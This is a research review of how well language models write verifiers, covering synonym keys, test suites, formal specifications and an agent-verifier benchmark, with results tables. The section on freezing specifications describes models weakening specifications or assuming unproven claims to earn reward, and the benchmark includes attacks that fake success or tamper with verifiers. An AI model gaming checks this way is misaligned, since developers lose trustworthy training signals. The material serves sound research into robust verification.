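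|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The 7B and 14B models caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The 72B model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed over five extra words for a key that needed none. Some of those may have been valid synonyms that WordNet lacks, but a developer who accepted all of the model's suggestions would still add many wrong answers to the key.

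Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1 for both the synonyms and the word lists. For the word lists, the reviewer could see all 15 candidates and the rule, so it did not have to generate the missing words unaided. Because GPT-5.1 proposed changes to most keys, including correct ones, they subtracted a false-alarm rate, the share of unchanged keys for which it proposed the same type of edit.

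| Task | Planted error | Caught | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Addition | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
| Words | Omission | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Synonyms | Addition | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Synonyms | Omission | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

On the word lists, the difference for additions is clearly above zero, while the difference for omissions could be due to chance. The paper's text gives smaller differences, 28 and 4 points, from an earlier run of the same test.

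The correction is crude because catching an omission requires naming the missing word, while adding any word to an unchanged key counts as a false alarm. A reviewer that added words at random would often raise false alarms but rarely name the right word, so the −27 points do not mean that GPT-5.1 was worse than guessing. The raw rates support the more modest conclusion that additions were easier to catch than omissions on both tasks, by a smaller factor than for the 7B and 14B models.

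Two other teams have found the same pattern on different material. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best of 14 models had an average F1 of 71%. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and they scored at least 86% on changes to code and nearly 100% on poems, far above their scores for deletions. Reasoning improved the results by only 7.9%, though these were models from 2025 or earlier.

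In that test the models had the complete original, so they could have found every omission by comparing the two texts line by line. The logical argument about unnamed candidates therefore cannot explain why they failed. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism in language models, which relates pieces of text to each other, handles gaps poorly because a gap contains no text to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation.

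In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of model judge on pairs of AI-written notes from medical consultations. The notes in each pair differed by one error, and they measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difference may be specific to models.

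Fox and colleagues improved detection by having a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one was in the note. The better of two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of those without one. This works because the transcript contains the facts to look for, whereas someone reviewing a synonym key has no comparable source.

### Sampling lists and filtering them

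If a model judges better than it lists, it might be able to repair its own answer keys. Chen and colleagues had each Qwen2.5 model write ten lists with some randomness, combined them, and asked the same model to judge every word in the combined list. The words it accepted became the new key. They predicted that the new key would beat a single list at every model size, but it did not.

| Qwen2.5 model | F1 of one list | Recall of ten lists combined | Precision of ten lists combined | F1 after filtering |
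|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 14B | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 72B | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The paper labels these results as coming from the word lists, but they almost certainly come from the synonyms. The scores for one list are close to the synonym scores and far below the 0.48 the 72B model scored on words. In another of the paper's experiments, combining only eight word lists gave that model a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.49 here. The precision of 0.05 is also too low for the word lists. If the 72B model had found about half of the 4.9 valid words on an average list at that precision, its combined answers would have contained around 50 words, but each list has only 15.

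WordNet, the synonym reference, is incomplete, so some words that survived the filter and counted as errors may have been valid. The filter was also not the only cause of the failure. Ten lists found only about half of WordNet's synonyms, so the answer key would have been incomplete even with a perfect filter.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rest of the failure to the model's poor judgment of words it had proposed itself. The low share of valid words in the combined list may matter at least as much. For the 72B model, filtering reduced recall only from 0.49 to 0.44, so the model kept about 90% of the valid words. It also accepted roughly 40% of the invalid ones, if we treat the averages as totals. The model could clearly tell valid words from invalid ones, but most of the words it accepted were still wrong because the list had around twenty invalid words for every valid one.

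On the word lists, the model can skip the sampling and judge all 15 words. This raised the 72B model's score from 0.48 to 0.72, so the experiment does not show that self-repair fails on these lists. The same approach would work for any verifier whose candidates a developer can list in advance, but for synonyms and most open-ended tasks, someone first has to find the candidates.

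## Experiments with test suites and formal specifications

In most programming tasks, nobody can list the candidate programs in advance, so a test suite has to correctly pass or fail programs its writer has never seen. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of authoring and judging on HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems. Each problem has a short description, a reference solution and a large set of tests, which the models did not see.

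### Test suites written from a description

Qwen2.5-7B and 14B first wrote candidate solutions. Of these, 1,560 passed the benchmark's own tests and 904 failed, and Chen and colleagues treated these results as ground truth. The tests are thorough but finite, so a few of the 1,560 passing solutions may contain mistakes the tests miss.

Each model then did two tasks in a single pass, without reasoning or running any code. When judging, it read the description and one solution, and answered yes or no. When authoring, it read only the description and wrote a test suite, a series of assertions that each state what the program must do with one input. A suite accepts a solution only if every assertion holds. A crash or a run of more than eight seconds counts as a rejection. Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment on MBPP+, a similar benchmark with 378 problems.

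| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 model | Judging: F1 | Suite: correct solutions accepted (TPR) | Suite: wrong solutions rejected (TNR) | Suite: F1 | Suite: normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 3B | 0.76 | 33% | 94% | 0.48 | 27 |
| HumanEval+ | 7B | 0.85 | 19% | 98% | 0.31 | 17 |
| HumanEval+ | 14B | 0.74 | 29% | 97% | 0.44 | 26 |
| HumanEval+ | 72B | 0.90 | 42% | 97% | 0.59 | 39 |
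| MBPP+ | 3B | 0.72 | 36% | 94% | 0.51 | 30 |
| MBPP+ | 7B | 0.83 | 21% | 98% | 0.34 | 19 |
| MBPP+ | 14B | 0.79 | 27% | 97% | 0.42 | 24 |
| MBPP+ | 72B | 0.87 | 44% | 97% | 0.60 | 41 |

The suites reject almost all wrong solutions, but they also reject most correct ones. Larger models are not reliably better, since the 7B model's suites accept fewer correct solutions than the 3B model's. On HumanEval+, the suites from two other open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, accepted the fewest correct solutions, at 10% and 5%. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of correct solutions and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%, although the models' judging scores were 0.87 and 0.93.

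Chen and colleagues asked the 14B model for test suites using four differently worded prompts. The suites accepted 29% of correct solutions with the worst prompt and 51% with the best.

F1 is a poor measure of the gap between judging and authoring here. Because 63% of the solutions in the HumanEval+ pool are correct, a verifier that passed every solution would have an F1 of 0.78, higher than any suite in the table and higher than the 3B and 14B models when judging. For those two models, the F1 scores do not show that judging separates correct from wrong solutions better than the suites do.

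The result is more certain for the 7B and 72B models. On this pool, their judging scores imply a normalised balanced accuracy of at least 40 for the 7B model and 59 for the 72B model, while their test suites reached 17 and 39.

### Why correct solutions fail

If a model writes one wrong assertion in a test suite, every correct solution to that problem fails, whereas misjudging a single solution produces only one wrong verdict. Suppose a model works out each expected output correctly nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent. Only 35% of its ten-assertion suites will then be free of mistakes. Asking for a thorough suite may therefore make false rejections more likely, because a longer suite has more assertions that could be wrong.

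The results fit this explanation. The 72B model's suites accepted 42% of all correct solutions, and they accepted the reference solution for a similar share of the problems, 39%. Most suites accepted either nearly all of the correct solutions to a problem or nearly none. In training, a model would learn nothing from a problem whose suite rejects every solution.

One HumanEval+ problem is to write a function that splits a string of parentheses into its separate balanced groups, ignoring spaces. The small test suite below, made up for illustration, contains the two main kinds of mistake.

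| Input | What the suite expects | Is this right? |
|---|---|---|
| `( ) (( ))` | the groups `()` and `(())` | Yes |
| `(()())()` | the single group `(()())()` | No, there are two groups, `(()())` and `()` |
| `(()` | an error of the type ValueError | The description does not ask for this |

All three inputs are reasonable. The second is paired with the wrong expected output; with the right one, it would catch a program that fails to separate adjacent groups. The third assertion tests for behavior that a careful programmer might add, but the description covers only balanced parentheses, so a program that does anything else with `(()` is still a valid solution. Either mistake alone makes the suite reject every ordinary correct program.

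The invented error comes from a real case. The 14B model's test suite for this problem required a ValueError for malformed input, so it rejected the benchmark's own reference solution.

Chen and colleagues checked how common such mistakes were in a separate set of 164 suites, one for each HumanEval+ problem, which the 14B model wrote from a stricter prompt. They ran the reference solution through each suite:

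| Result for the reference solution | Suites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The suite accepted it | 34 | 21% |
| An assertion failed | 115 | 70% |
| The suite crashed | 15 | 9% |

Of the 130 test suites that rejected the reference solution, 15 crashed. The other 115 ran but contained incorrect tests, so a developer who checked only for crashes would have missed them.

The inputs in these suites were mostly good. Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected output with the reference solution's output. The suites that then accepted the reference solution still rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions. The suites that still rejected the reference solution all contained an invented error requirement, which changing an output value cannot fix.

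### Reasoning helps one model but not the other

A little reasoning almost closed the gap between writing and judging on the word lists. Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment with test suites for 80 HumanEval+ problems, using the lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Reasoning | Suite: correct solutions accepted | Suite: F1 | Judging: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 39% | 0.558 | 0.867 |
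| GPT-5.1 | On | 32% | 0.477 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 49% | 0.650 | 0.924 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 79% | 0.864 | 0.960 |

With reasoning, Opus 4.8 improved greatly, and its gap between judging and authoring fell from 0.274 to 0.096. Its suites still rejected about a fifth of correct solutions. Reasoning did not clearly help GPT-5.1. Its suites appeared to get worse, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

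Chen and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may have led GPT-5.1 to invent more requirements. Another possible cause is the 900-token limit on each suite, since a suite cut off mid-line would not run and would reject everything.

Two models tested on 80 problems are not enough to show whether reasoning usually fixes test suites. The models also used only a low level of reasoning and could not run code. A model with a Python interpreter could write a solution, run it on the chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

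### Stating a rule and working out examples

Even the 3B model wrote an almost perfect checking function in the word-list control, yet the 72B model's test suites rejected more than half of correct programs. According to Chen and colleagues, the difference arises because the word-list prompt supplied the rule, whereas a model writing a test suite has to derive the required behaviour from prose and a few examples.

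This explains the invented errors well. A description rarely lists everything a program is free to do, so the test writer has to decide whether to test unbalanced parentheses. If the prompt had included a rule for such input, the model could have copied it.

This explanation fits the wrong expected outputs less well. Qwen2.5-7B and 14B wrote the pool of solutions themselves, and 63% were correct. The models could therefore usually derive the required behaviour well enough to write a working program, but their suites accepted only 19% and 29% of correct solutions. Much of the difficulty is probably in calculating the expected outputs, which a model has to do itself, in a single pass, instead of leaving the calculation to the computer as it does when it writes a program. This is why developers often have a reference solution produce the expected outputs.

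A 2024 study by Konstantinou and colleagues found, according to Chen and colleagues, that language models are better at generating test oracles than at classifying which oracles are correct. This seems to contradict the main result, but the tasks were different. Konstantinou and colleagues asked for a single assertion, so one mistake could not invalidate a whole suite, and their models judged assertions instead of solutions. The same study found that generated oracles tend to record what a program does, even when that differs from what it should do. This can happen when the test writer sees the code, but the test writers in the HumanEval+ experiment saw only the description.

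### Preconditions and postconditions

If calculating expected outputs is the main difficulty, models should do better when they instead write conditions that a computer can check. These conditions form a specification, which usually has a precondition that defines the inputs the program must handle and a postcondition that defines what must be true of the result.

A program that returns the largest number in a list has the precondition that the list is not empty. A model might write the postcondition as "the result is at least as large as every element". For the list [3,1,2], this accepts 3, but it also accepts 4 and every larger number. The specification needs a second condition, that the result is one of the elements. A postcondition can also be too strict. If it required the result to be an element larger than all the others, no answer would satisfy it for [3,3,1], and even a correct program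 would fail.

A developer can run a program on some inputs and check each result against the specification's postcondition, or use a proof checker to prove that the program meets the specification for every input. But if the specification included only the first condition above, a proof checker would certify a program that returns the maximum plus 1.

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) is an early study of whether models can turn a comment in ordinary language into a postcondition that a program can check, a task it named nl2postcond. It proposed separate measures of whether a postcondition allows correct behaviour and whether it excludes incorrect behaviour. The study concluded that language models were good at the task. Their postconditions could detect 64 real bugs from the history of large Java projects.

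A postcondition can detect a bug and still be too weak to use as a training verifier. One that only requires the result to be positive will catch any bug that produces a negative number, but it may still accept thousands of other wrong answers.

### CodeSpecBench

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *CodeSpecBench*. They criticise nl2postcond for using fairly simple problems and leaving out preconditions. In their benchmark, a model reads a description and writes two Python functions, one for the precondition and one for the postcondition. One of their examples is the two-index task described earlier, and the specification they give does check that the indices are distinct.

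The first part of the benchmark has 2,494 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Three language models generated inputs for each problem, and LeetCode's judging system determined which were valid and supplied the correct outputs. To get realistic wrong outputs, Chen, Dai and colleagues had three models attempt the problems and kept the outputs that differed from the correct ones. Each problem has about 100 valid cases and 118 invalid ones on average. A specification passes only if it accepts every valid case and rejects every invalid one.

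The second part uses 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs and feature requests in Python projects. The model reads the issue and the relevant code, then writes conditions for the functions involved. The benchmark attaches these conditions to the functions and runs the project's tests. The conditions should hold in the repaired version of the project and fail in the version with the bug.

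The table gives the share of specifications that met each standard, for some of the 15 models.

| Model | LeetCode: accepts every valid case | LeetCode: rejects every invalid case | LeetCode: both | Projects: accepts every valid case | Projects: rejects every invalid case | Projects: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
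| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 81.9% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 65.8% | 28.1% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 1.2% |

Every model wrote a fully correct specification for fewer than half of the LeetCode problems, and the best result on the projects was 20.2%. Chen, Dai and colleagues conclude that specifications for the LeetCode problems tend to be too loose, while those for the projects tend to be too strict.

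The first conclusion depends on the all-or-nothing scoring. When each case is scored separately, GPT-5-mini's LeetCode specifications accepted 88.5% of valid cases and rejected 95.5% of invalid ones, so by that measure they are slightly too strict. They fail the all-or-nothing test more often on invalid cases because one wrong acceptance among more than a hundred cases is enough to fail it.

The share of specifications that accept every valid case is a reasonable guide to how many tasks would reward correct programs in training, because a correct program gives a valid output for every test input and one false rejection can fail it. A wrong program often gives several wrong outputs, and the verifier needs to reject only one of them, so the share of specifications that reject every invalid case probably understates how well they catch wrong programs.

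Two models appear in both experiments, so their test suites can be compared with their specifications. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote HumanEval+ suites that accepted 26% of correct solutions, and LeetCode specifications that accepted every valid case for 66% of the problems. The figures for Qwen3-14B were 32% and 63%. The problems and measures differ, and part of the improvement comes from looser checks, since Qwen3-32B's specifications accepted about a fifth of the invalid cases. Still, the results fit the idea that models write verifiers with fewer false rejections when they don't have to calculate the outputs themselves.

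### Where the specifications go wrong

On the LeetCode problems, wrong conditions on input types and numeric ranges caused 48% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 54% of those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. Like the invented ValueError, these were mistakes about which inputs the task covers.

These mistakes matter less if a developer supplies the test inputs and needs only the postcondition. Chen, Dai and colleagues report that about 60% of GPT-5-mini's postconditions, judged alone, passed for common problem types such as arrays and strings, compared with 47% for whole specifications. The postcondition rate fell to 48% for tree problems and 22% for binary search trees, where a condition has to hold throughout a branching structure.

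On the projects, about two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures came from more basic problems, such as missing imports, wrong function signatures or checks that never ran. An author who could run the code would probably fix many of these. The remaining third were mistakes in the conditions themselves, and most of these made the specification too strict. One specification listed the types that a function could return but left out ordinary decimal numbers, which are a valid result. Another required an internal setting to have a particular value, although an implementation could behave correctly without it.

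The second mistake is serious in a verifier used for training, because it penalises a solver for writing a correct program in a way the author did not have in mind.

Chen, Dai and colleagues also argue that writing a specification is much harder than solving the task. Qwen3-32B solved 71.2% of the LeetCode problems but wrote a passing specification for only 13.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 77.2% of the SWE-bench issues and wrote passing specifications for 21.0%.

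However, the specifications are held to a stricter standard, because they must separate valid from invalid inputs without error, which a solution never has to do. The solving rates for the projects also come from the developers' own reports and may have been measured under more favourable conditions. The comparison shows that a high solving rate does not guarantee good specifications, but the size of the difference means little.

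An imperfect specification can still be useful for choosing between solutions. Chen, Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write ten solutions to each LeetCode problem, along with a specification and five test inputs. A solution chosen at random was correct 71.2% of the time, and the one that best satisfied the specification was correct 73.9% of the time. For the 8B model, the rates were 59.4% and 62.2%. A specification that wrongly rejects every solution does no harm here, because it ranks them all equally, but in training it would mean that no solution earned a reward.

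### Specifications for proof checkers

CodeSpecBench tests specifications by running them, so it does not depend on a model's skill at writing proofs. Developers who want a guarantee for every input need a specification in the language of a proof tool, which adds difficulties. In the VeriFast study, for example, a model could fail because it misunderstood the task or because it did not know the tool well enough.

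*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tries to separate these causes. Its agents read problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and write preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. Each agent gets the Verus documentation and source code, a worked example, advice from Verus experts and the code that will evaluate its specification. It can also test the specification on sample cases any number of times and read the error messages. This setup is meant to ensure that any remaining failures come from the difficulty of formalizing the problem rather than from unfamiliar syntax.

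Testing on samples removes one of the main limitations of the single-pass experiments, because the agent can see when its specification rejects a valid sample and correct the error. Samples of correct behaviour help less when the specification is missing a condition, because a specification that is too loose accepts them all.

### Freezing a specification

When the same model writes both the program and the specification, it can easily earn a reward by weakening the specification until the program meets it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, note that earlier studies have found weakened specifications when models write both. Their own training system fixes the specification in advance and requires the model to return it unchanged.

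One of their examples is a method that searches an array for a number x and returns a position. The specification has three conditions:

- The result is between 0 and the length of the array.
- If the result is less than the length, the element at that position is x.
- No element before that position is x.

Together, these conditions allow exactly one result, which is the first position of x, or the length of the array if x does not occur. Without the third condition, the proof checker would certify a program that always returns the length without searching the array, because that program meets the first two conditions for every input.

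Ma and colleagues guard against this with two checks. The first extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, so it catches any condition the model has added, removed or changed. The second looks for commands that tell the proof checker to accept a claim without proof. These commands let programmers leave parts of a proof for later, but a model could use them to assume what it has to prove.

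The reward also gives partial credit. The proof checker breaks a specification down into smaller claims, and the model earns a score between 0 and 1 for the weighted share of them that it proves. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, altering the specification costs 1, and assuming a claim costs 3. The penalties are large enough to make cheating worse than an honest failure:

| Submission | Score |
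|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| A claim assumed without proof | −2 or lower |

The number of claims is also fixed before the model starts. Otherwise the model could raise its score by adding trivial claims and proving them.

The training worked well by its own standard. On DafnyBench, a set of human-written programs in the verification language Dafny, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had to write both the program and its proof. The share of held-out tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% after training with a pass-or-fail reward under the same conditions.

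These figures measure how often the model met the specification it was given, not whether the specification was right. Another experiment gives some idea of how far a proof can be from a solution to the original problem. For issues in real Python projects, the model had to repair the project and also prove that a small separate program had the required behaviour. Before training, 76.1% of its attempts included a complete proof, but only 59.6% repaired the project, as judged by its tests. During training, these rates peaked at 88.1% and 72.5%.

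In at least 16% of the attempts before training, therefore, the proof was complete but the repair failed. The specifications may still have been correct in some of those cases. The proof covers the separate program, so the model may have proved the right behaviour there and then made a mistake in the project's code.

Freezing the specification prevents the model in training from weakening it, but someone still has to write it correctly. Both checks use the original specification as the standard. If the frozen specification for the largest number in a list had only its first condition, a program that returned the maximum plus 1 could earn the full score, and neither check would detect the error.

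## A benchmark of verifiers written by agents

The models in the last two sections mostly wrote their verifiers without running any code. An agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop, can explore the task's environment, run programs and test a draft before delivering it. Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench to measure how reliable agent-written verifiers are.

### What the agent receives and delivers

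The agent gets the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, along with a description of the verifier's input and output. Within 90 minutes, it has to deliver one program that returns PASS or FAIL for any candidate solution. It never sees the benchmark's own verifier or test cases, so it can test its draft only on candidates it writes itself.

The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks for agents and fall into three types.

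| Task type | What the verifier judges | Tasks | Valid cases | Invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The functions a solver called, and their arguments | 95 | 734 | 2,214 |
| State | A solver's actions and their effect on an environment, such as a shop's database | 80 | 642 | 769 |
| Code | A patch to a software project | 47 | 190 | 444 |

The benchmark has 4,993 hidden test cases, about 22 per task. Each task has one reference solution (222 cases) and several valid variants (1,344 cases). Most variants change only formatting or other irrelevant details, but 504 use a different implementation or sequence of actions. The invalid cases are 2,629 ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 attacks. An attack may exploit a gap in the checks, fake a sign of success or interfere with the verifier.

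### Auditing the test cases

A benchmark of verifiers needs correct labels, and both the new test cases and the source benchmarks' own verifiers could contain mistakes. Yin and colleagues therefore put them through six checks:

- **Replay:** the source verifier's verdict on each case must match the label that the case got when it was written.
- **Repeatability:** a second run from the same starting state must give the same verdict.
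- **Provenance:** each recorded verdict must link to the exact case and verifier version that produced it.
- **Consistency:** two cases that look identical to the verifier must not have opposite labels.
- **Trivial verifiers:** the cases must expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
- **Mutation:** when the auditors alter one check in the source verifier, at least one case must get a different verdict.

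The two-index task from the first section shows what the mutation check adds. Suppose the auditors delete the condition that the indices must be distinct. If every case has a target of 5, no verdict changes, and the suite fails the audit. The suite passes once someone adds a case such as (1,1) with a target of 4.

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the source benchmarks. They tried 1,410 alterations, and the cases for the remaining 222 tasks detected all of them.

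Mutation testing can only alter checks that the source verifier already has, so it cannot reveal a requirement the verifier never tested. On the tasks that remain, every label equals the source verifier's verdict. If both are wrong about a case, an agent that gets it right loses credit. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the label and the verdict does not prove the label is correct.

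### Results for current models

In the main comparison, 19 models ran in the same harness, Pi, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the loop. The table shows normalised balanced accuracy, defined earlier, for eight of the models. A verifier that always returns the same verdict scores 0 on this measure.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted (TPR) | Invalid solutions rejected (TNR) | Normalised balanced accuracy | Attacks accepted |
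|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.1% | 80.8% | 48.8 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 57.6% | 82.6% | 40.2 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 | 9.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

All 19 models accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Crashes and timeouts also earn no credit, but for every model, most of the valid solutions that did not pass received an explicit FAIL from the verifier.

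The type of task made a large difference. These are averages over the 19 models:

| Task type | TPR | TNR | Best normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

No model accepted even half of the valid solutions to state tasks. On tool-call tasks, eight models accepted valid solutions more reliably than they rejected invalid ones, so the overall tendency to reject too much comes mainly from state and code tasks. One likely reason is that a tool-call instruction often determines the correct calls almost completely, while there are many ways to reach a required database state or repair a program. The task types also come from different benchmarks with different test cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of task type.

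Accepted attacks show the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.8's verifiers accepted 31.1% of attacks on tool-call tasks, 0.5% on state tasks and none on code tasks.

### Verifiers that reject everything

A developer worried about reward hacking needs to test a verifier on valid solutions as well as attacks, because a useless verifier that rejects every candidate also resists every attack. On the code tasks, the verifiers written by GPT-5.1 and Kimi K3 both accepted 0.0% of attacks, but Kimi K3's accepted 79.5% of valid patches and GPT-5.1's accepted none.

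Yin and colleagues call a verifier "all-reject" if it returns FAIL on every test case for its task. In archived results for nine models, all-reject verifiers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

The same pattern appeared in a separate batch of verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote under four combinations of harness and reasoning effort. Depending on the combination, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers were all-reject, 123 to 135 accepted every valid case, and only 16 to 23 accepted some valid cases and rejected others. So an average TPR of about 67% doesn't mean a typical verifier accepts two thirds of valid solutions. The test suites in the previous section were similarly all-or-nothing.

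As with those suites, a model in training would learn nothing from a task whose verifier fails every solution. However, a verifier that returns FAIL on every test case may still accept other valid solutions, because the valid cases for a task are often close variants of one reference solution and a single mistaken check can reject them all. Training on such a verifier would steer the model towards the solutions the verifier happens to accept.

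### The bank-card case

One state task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, involves a bank customer who wants to close a credit card. The solver has to submit the customer's application for another card and record the reason for the closure. Its permitted tools include a query that looks up the customer's past payment disputes without changing any data.

GPT-6 Astra, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, wrote a verifier that treated the use of any tool outside an allowed list as an unauthorised change. The list was meant to catch solvers that make unrelated changes to the customer's account, but it left out the dispute query, even though the query was in the tool list the agent had received.

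All nine valid test cases use the dispute query. The verifier rejected each one with the message "Unrelated or unsupported mutation", without replaying the solver's actions to check their effects.

The agent had tried to test its verifier on a solution it considered valid. This solution did not use the dispute query, so it could not have exposed the gap in the list. The test returned FAIL because the agent had used up its allowed runs in the environment, so the verifier could not replay the solution. In its final message, the agent acknowledged that it had not finished testing valid solutions, but it delivered the verifier anyway.

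### Why self-testing missed the mistakes

Yin and colleagues read the code and working records of selected GPT-6 Astra verifiers to find out why the verifiers rejected valid solutions. In 16 verifiers, the researchers traced the rejections to a condition that the task does not impose.

| What the verifier wrongly rejected | Verifiers | Valid cases failed | Outcome of the agent's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
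| Changes to certain source files | 3 | 12 | Valid solutions passed, but only kinds that the check allows |
| Other permitted ways of writing a value | 5 | 35 | Valid solutions passed, but only kinds that the check allows |
| Tool calls that the customer may make | 3 | 27 | No valid solution passed |
| Read-only queries | 2 | 18 | No valid solution passed |
| Items missing from a list of keywords | 3 | 27 | No valid solution passed |

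In half of these verifiers, the agent tested only solutions that shared its mistaken assumption. One task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop solvers from tampering with the tests. But Django also has ordinary source files with that name, and all four valid test cases change one of them.

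The agent's own test patch changed a different file, `query.py`. The agent fixed technical faults until this patch passed and an incorrect one failed. More test patches for `query.py` would not have revealed the mistake, and neither would more incorrect patches, since a verifier should reject those anyway. The verifier counts as all-reject on the benchmark, even though it passed the agent's patch.

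On the same task, GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code wrote a verifier that protected the test files, allowed changes to ordinary source files and then ran the repaired program. It accepted all four valid patches. Both verifiers rejected all ten invalid patches, so the ban on `__init__.py` did not catch any more of them.

Qwen3.7 Plus made a similar mistake on a task that involves comparing DNA sequences. The tool's description says the type of mutation is optional and defaults to "insertion". Its verifier treated a missing value as an empty string and rejected four of nine valid cases for leaving it out. Every valid solution in the agent's own tests included the value.

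For the other eight verifiers in the table, the agent never saw a valid solution pass. The bank-card verifier is one of these. Another had to find an order with three office items, using a list of keywords that included "headset" but not "headphones". It counted only two of the correct order's three office items, so it rejected all nine valid cases. One complete test on the real order would probably have exposed the error.

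Requiring an agent to see one valid solution pass before delivering its verifier would have flagged all eight verifiers, but would not necessarily have fixed them. In the bank-card case, the agent's test solution could have passed with the list of tools unchanged. Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent should also trace each condition to something in the task, then test the condition by changing a detail that the task leaves free. They did not test whether this works.

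Yin and colleagues chose these verifiers to explain failures they had already observed, so the counts do not show how common each mistake is. An unclear interface may also have caused some rejections. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark in which solvers write code to operate apps, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected any code with an import statement, including a valid test case that has two. The instructions did not fully specify the form of the code, and Yin and colleagues left this verifier out of the 16. Nobody has established how much of the low TPR on state tasks comes from this kind of mismatch.

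### More reasoning effort

Yin and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low and high reasoning effort on all 222 tasks. With higher effort, its normalised balanced accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.5 in Pi but fell from 60.5 to 59.2 in Claude Code.

These small changes are the net result of larger gains and losses. Higher effort improved results on code tasks by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but worsened results on state tasks by 5.4 and 3.6 points. On tool-call tasks in Pi, the high-effort verifiers accepted 63 more valid cases, but they accepted 128 invalid cases that the low-effort verifiers had rejected and corrected only three false acceptances.

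The limit on running code may have held back the high-effort agents. Each agent could run code in the environment up to 20 times per task, for both exploration and testing. On the 127 state and code tasks, the number of runs that hit this limit rose from 4 at low effort to 77 at high effort in Pi, and from 21 to 98 in Claude Code. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the high-effort agent in Pi hit the limit before it had written a first version of its verifier, which never happened at low effort. A higher limit might produce a different result, although code tasks improved despite the limit.

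### Other harnesses

Seven of the models also ran in a harness from their own developer. The table shows the effect on normalised balanced accuracy for five of them.

| Model | Developer's harness | In Pi | In the developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 54.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 52.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 35.7 | 50.7 |
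| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini CLI | 14.2 | 5.0 |

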